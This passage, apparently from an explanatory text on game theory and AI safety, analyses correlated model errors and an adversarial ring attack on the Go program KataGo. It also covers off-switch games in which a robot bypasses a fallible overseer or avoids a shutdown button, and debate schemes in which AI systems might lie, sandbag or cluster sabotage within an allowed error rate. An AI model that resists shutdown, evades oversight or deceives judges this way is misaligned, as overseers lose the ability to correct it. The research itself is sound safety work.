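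Across all the games, Qwen switched actions from one round to the next 94 per cent of the time. Independent errors cannot explain this, because a player who chooses A with a fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Mutual tit-for-tat cannot explain it either, because it makes players alternate in opposite phases, which the copies did not do. When the copies could exchange a short message before each round, the average switching rate for all four models fell from 64 to 19 per cent, and their payoffs rose.

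Two copies of an AI agent that always fail together are an extreme case of the shared fault in the insurance example. The insurance policy that perfect equilibrium rules out would then be the only one that ever paid out.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Errors are therefore less independent across vendors than one might hope.

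*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. It measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. An AI supervisor may therefore be most lenient towards the errors it is least able to detect. Both studies used test questions rather than games, so they show that AI systems' errors are correlated in general, but only suggest how large the correlation would be in games.

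How much correlated errors matter for the theory depends on the game. When two players each choose a complete plan once, each faces only one opponent's mistakes, so it doesn't matter whether mistakes are independent across players. In larger groups, assuming independence can be badly wrong. Suppose five agents each fail one per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together once in ten billion rounds. If half of each agent's failures come from a shared fault, all five fail together about once in 200 rounds. The proof that a perfect equilibrium exists remains correct, but the equilibrium strategies may be suited to independent failures rather than the shared failures that occur.

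A single opponent's mistakes within a game tree are also correlated, because a model that ignores its cards, or prefers whichever option is labeled A, will make a second mistake for the same reason as the first.

### Errors that an adversary can choose

An opponent who understands a model's habits can cause it to make errors. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's activations recorded the opponent's first and latest moves more clearly than those in the middle. They suggest that an opponent could therefore cooperate at the start, cheat in the middle and cooperate again towards the end without much penalty. They did not test this strategy against the model.

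The best-documented case of such an attack is in Go. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo blundered. Amateurs could still beat the attacker.

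In the most effective version, the attacker places a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, which the attacker then slowly encircles. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring, and its capture decides the game. The method also worked against other strong programs, and people could learn it. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the study's authors, had used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

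The Go program KataGo was vulnerable to an attack that used ring-shaped groups of stones. An exact equilibrium strategy would have been safe from this attack, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game without hidden information, but KataGo only approximates one. Its training covers the positions that arise when strong players meet, which rarely include such groups. Its average strength was therefore a poor predictor of how it would play in these positions.

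Adding random slips to the training would probably not have helped much. Suppose a player slips one per cent of the time and then picks any of 250 legal moves at random. The chance that slips produce a particular series of 20 moves is about 10⁻⁸⁸. A refined equilibrium would still include a good reply in the resulting position, but a program that learns from examples will never encounter that position in training, even though an attacker can reach it in every game.

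KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against newly trained attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

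## When the overseer makes mistakes

The player who makes mistakes may also be the person supervising the AI system. Supervisors sometimes stop a system when it is doing well and let it continue when it is not. A system that takes these mistakes into account has to decide when to accept correction, and it may decide differently than its designers want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act without waiting for the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

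If the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, because the human allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks either outcome is possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want.

### How many mistakes are too many?

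Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability p in either case. Acting at once earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. Deferring earns +1 if the action is good and the human allows it, and −1 if the action is bad and the human fails to stop it. The average is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

Deferring therefore beats acting when p is below 1 − q, and it beats switching off when p is below q. A robot that would otherwise act expects to be wrong with probability 1 − q, so it defers only to a human who makes mistakes less often than that.

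| Probability q that the action is good | Average from acting | Average from deferring if p = 2% | Deferring is best if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1% |

A human who is wrong two per cent of the time is accurate enough for the first two robots but not for the third. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the human has to be, whether or not the robot's confidence is justified.

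Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any distribution of payoffs and any pattern of human error. They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose goals are sometimes reversed, so the robot may face either a partner or an opponent. To decide whether to defer, the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average values of good and bad actions, and the human's error rate for each kind of action. Deferring is better than acting when the expected harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions exceeds the expected benefit lost by stopping good ones.

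High stakes can therefore make the robot much more tolerant of human error. If a bad action loses 50 instead of 1, the robot with q = 0.99 defers as long as the human errs less than about 34 per cent of the time, rather than one per cent.

The formula also implies that a robot is more likely to bypass a cautious overseer than a lax one. With q = 0.99 and payoffs of ±1 again, a human who catches every bad action but also stops two per cent of the good ones prevents an average loss of 0.01 but forgoes an average gain of 0.0198. The robot therefore prefers to act at once. If the human instead misses half the bad actions but never stops a good one, deferring is still better than acting because it prevents some harm.

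Human mistakes may also depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, which makes serious mistakes rare. A human who errs two per cent of the time when the action is worth ±1 would err less than once in 100,000 decisions when it is worth ±3. But this assumes that the human understands what is at stake. In their counterexample, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because a toddler could not tell what was wrong with the car's driving, however serious the problem.

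### A tremble against the off switch

At q = 1 the robot is certain that the action is good. If the human never makes mistakes, acting and deferring both earn 1, so there is a Nash equilibrium in which the robot defers and the human always lets it continue. If the human stops the robot by mistake with any probability ε > 0, deferring earns 1 − ε and acting still earns 1, so acting is better. Deferring is therefore weakly dominated, and this equilibrium is neither trembling-hand perfect nor quasi-perfect.

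This conclusion follows from Selten's definition, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not state it. Their closest result is a corollary about a robot that is certain of the action's value. Deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is perfectly rational.

When q = 0.99 and the human never makes mistakes, deferring is strictly better than acting, so it passes every test based on vanishing trembles. But if the human errs at a fixed rate of two per cent, the robot acts instead, just as the same error rate reverses Row's choice in the game between Row and Column.

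Refinements select behaviour that is robust under the payoffs and probabilities in the agent's own model. If the model is right, bypassing a fallible human can be best for the human too, as with the toddler. But suppose a robot is certain that its actions are good when only 70 per cent of them are, and the human errs five per cent of the time. The robot expects to earn 1 by acting and 0.95 by deferring, so it acts. In fact, acting earns 0.4 on average, while deferring would earn 0.65. People want an off switch largely for cases like this, where the robot misjudges its own reliability.

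Designers could make the robot less certain, but a robot that always defers cannot do much on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that exaggerating this uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot can misjudge the human's error rate. With q = 0.9, deferring is better than acting only if the human errs less than 10 per cent of the time. If the human errs 2 per cent of the time but the robot believes the rate is 12 per cent, the robot acts and earns 0.80 instead of 0.88. If the human errs 12 per cent of the time but the robot believes the rate is 2 per cent, the robot defers and earns 0.78 instead of 0.80. A robot that trusts the human too much can discover its error by seeing the results of the human's decisions,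 but one that trusts the human too little never defers and so collects no evidence to correct its estimate.

Errors in the robot's own goals can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies them in games where a robot tries to learn a human's goals from instructions. A safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program that turns the loss of 50 into a gain of 54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it expects the action to earn at least 2. In five per cent of games, the robot has the error and the risky action loses 50. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game. The other games earn at most 2 each, so the human loses on average.

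Carey then tried several ways to add a shutdown button.

| Design | What a robot with the sign error does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| The program forces the robot to obey | Stops | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but able to avoid situations where the button works | Avoids them | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as healthy robots do too | 0 |
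| As above, with compensation for what shutting down costs the robot | Stops if avoiding the button costs a little, avoids it if that pays a little | Positive or negative |

The third design fails because of a small tremble. The robot assumes that the human acts at random less than one per cent of the time. The robot's faulty payoffs imply that a rational human would let it continue, but it can rule out a mistaken shutdown only by staying away from the button.

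A defender of uncertain robots can reply that Carey's robot assigns zero probability to its own error. If it gave the sign error its true probability of ten per cent, and expected a mistaken stop only once in 200 cases, a stop order would raise the joint probability of the error and the bad outcome to about 91 per cent, and the robot would obey. Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. He concludes that the theorems about uncertain robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a small, verified module that can stop the robot even if the rest of the program is faulty, together with goals that give the robot no reason to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

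### Two agents and one overseer

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second agent. In one version, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary and can either choose between two moves itself or ask a human, who has seen the adversary's move. If the human is rational and shares the agent's goals, asking is worthwhile whenever the agent is at all uncertain which move is better. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than the best move the agent could choose on its own. Between these extremes, the agent generally tolerates more human error when it is less certain which game it is playing.

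In another version, two agents can each ask the human for guidance. They are unsure whether each has one best action regardless of what the other does, or whether the game is more like matching pennies, where each wants to outguess the other. For some combinations of beliefs, an agent asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational. A likely reason is that when players randomise in equilibrium, each player's probabilities must keep the other indifferent, so a player may choose an option less often even as it improves. Dable-Heath and colleagues computed this for small games in which the human follows a fixed rule, but it shows that agents don't always defer more to a better overseer.

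### Slip or information?

When the human stops the robot, the robot can treat the order as a slip or as evidence that the action was bad. In the game with payoffs of ±1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action was bad as

(1 − q)(1 − p) / [(1 − q)(1 − p) + qp].

With q = 0.7 and p = 0.05, the probability that a stop order is correct is 89 per cent. With q = 0.99 and p = 0.02, it is only 33 per cent, so the robot would regard about two stops in three as slips. The probability is above one half exactly when p is below 1 − q, which is also the condition for the robot to prefer deferring to acting. The robot therefore defers only if it would think a stop order more likely to be right than wrong.

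Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two interpretations in a formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

σ²s − |μ|c.

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value. The robot would lose |μ|c if interventions were random, but it gains σ²s because they depend on the action's value. As in forward induction, the robot learns from an intervention only if it treats the intervention as a deliberate choice.

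If a second overseer with the same error rate independently stops the robot with q = 0.99, the probability that the action was bad rises from 33 to 96 per cent. But if both overseers have misread the same report, the second stop adds no information. This may often happen with AI supervisors, whose errors are correlated.

According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot may remain unsure of the human's goal even if the human is perfectly rational, because the same order can be best for two different goals. A human might order the robot to stop because its plan is harmful, or only because they need it for something else. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the theoretical possibility that a self-modifying agent could lose the ability to represent a concept such as consent, and would then treat corrections about it as noise.

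A robot could instead obey every stop order, even one it doubts, and act on its doubts only afterwards, for instance by asking the human for confirmation. The robot with q = 0.99 estimates that deferring to a human who errs two per cent of the time lowers the expected payoff by 0.01 per decision. But if fewer than 98 per cent of its actions are in fact good, deferring is the better policy.

### Debate near equilibrium

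An overseer may also be unable to judge an answer without help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, not everything about both places.

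The debate is a zero-sum game, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both systems will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that training will find approximate equilibria and remain stable near them. If it doesn't, the systems might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to an occasional dishonest opponent.

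This is the familiar problem of play off the equilibrium path. Two honest debaters never have to refute a lie, so they get no practice at it. Training could force each system to lie occasionally, much as the modified version of counterfactual regret minimisation forces players to try every action. But this would train systems to deceive, and Irving and colleagues see it as an advantage of debate that neither debater has to lie.

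Training also reaches only an approximate equilibrium. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than α by changing strategy. Suppose a lie lowers a debater's average payoff by δ. In an exact equilibrium the debater never lies, however small δ is, but in an α-approximate equilibrium it may lie in up to a fraction α/δ of debates. With α = 0.01, that is at most two per cent of debates if a lie lowers its payoff by 0.5. If a subtle lie lowers its payoff by only 0.01, the debater may lie every time.

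If the judge in a debate picks the wrong winner at random with probability p, this multiplies the difference in expected payoff between honest and dishonest play by 1 − 2p. Random errors therefore weaken the incentive to be honest but do not reverse it as long as p is below one half. Systematic errors can reverse it. If judges always accept a certain falsehood, asserting it is the winning strategy even in an exact equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. A majority vote of several judges would reduce random errors, but not a bias that most of them share.

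### Tolerating a fraction of errors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Their system does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research. The argument has four steps:

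1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps this fraction below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

In this argument, ε is the share of answers that are wrong, not the probability of a tremble, and it never goes to zero. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones.

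The first step could fail if a debater deliberately avoids strong arguments so that training does not reinforce them. One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not withholding them. This test resembles measuring exploitability and, like the tests on Go programs, reveals only the weaknesses that the newly trained opponent finds.

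For the fourth step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible. They argue that sabotage would take several bad actions. If a project involves 1,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, the system makes one error per project on average. If sabotage takes ten errors and errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one project is about one in ten million.

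But the same average allows ten errors in every tenth project and none in the others. The system could then sabotage ten per cent of projects without exceeding its error rate. A limit on average errors therefore protects a project only if the errors don't cluster. Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre after each project to prevent coordination between projects, but this doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a project.

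The argument works only in low-stakes settings, where a few decisions cannot do much damage before the next round of training. If one action can cause a disaster, the fourth step fails because any tolerated error may be that action. The third step also fails, because further training corrects a mistake only after the system has made it. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose many candidate actions and debating them before it carries one out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. They also say the argument is not strong with current techniques, even when the stakes are low.

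### Arguments that survive small errors

The second step needs a debate in which lies reliably lose. A dishonest debater can avoid losing by breaking an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. But if the dishonest one divides all possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor, its opponent has to find a range that does, which may be computationally infeasible.

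*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving the debaters different tasks. A prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim for further debate and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward grows with the size of the error it correctly identifies. In the example, the estimator can assign a little doubt to every range. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it cannot gain by challenging any of these estimates.

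The estimator can also defeat correct arguments this way if they depend on many subclaims all being true. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. A chain of 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. If each step fails one per cent of the time and no two fail together, the conclusion always fails.

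Unlike Selten's trembles, the errors in this definition need not be independent. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that invalidated the main theorem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee for approximate Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy first. Unlike ordinary Nash equilibrium, their definition requires the estimator to respond almost optimally to every strategy the prover might choose, including dishonest ones the prover never uses in equilibrium.

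The theorem also specifies how close to equilibrium training must come. Let α be the most that either side can gain by changing its strategy. For a debate of depth d, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if α is below ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. α must be this small because the reward for a correct initial answer is at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest prover can recover from an estimator who lies early. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time if α is below about 0.00004, when the largest single reward is 1. With ρ = 100, the limit is 10⁻¹⁰. The prover must also be able to give a stable argument, and answer all its subclaims, for all but an equally small fraction of questions.

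If no stable argument exists, the estimator can still prevent a dishonest prover from winning on average. The debate therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. The protocol resembles a maximin strategy in that it gives up some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones.

### Which equilibrium fits AI systems?

Buhl and colleagues use approximate global equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues use Nash equilibrium. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists the choice of solution concept for interactions between AI systems as an open question. For example, it says subgame perfection may be too narrow when AI systems can credibly commit to a course of action, such as by sharing some of their code.

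In the threat game, for example, subgame perfection rules out White's threat. But if Black can read White's program and see that it will carry out the threat, Black has to take it seriously.

AISI also asks whether other models of limited rationality would predict different equilibria in debate, and what exactly it means for the AI systems in a safety scheme to be independent.
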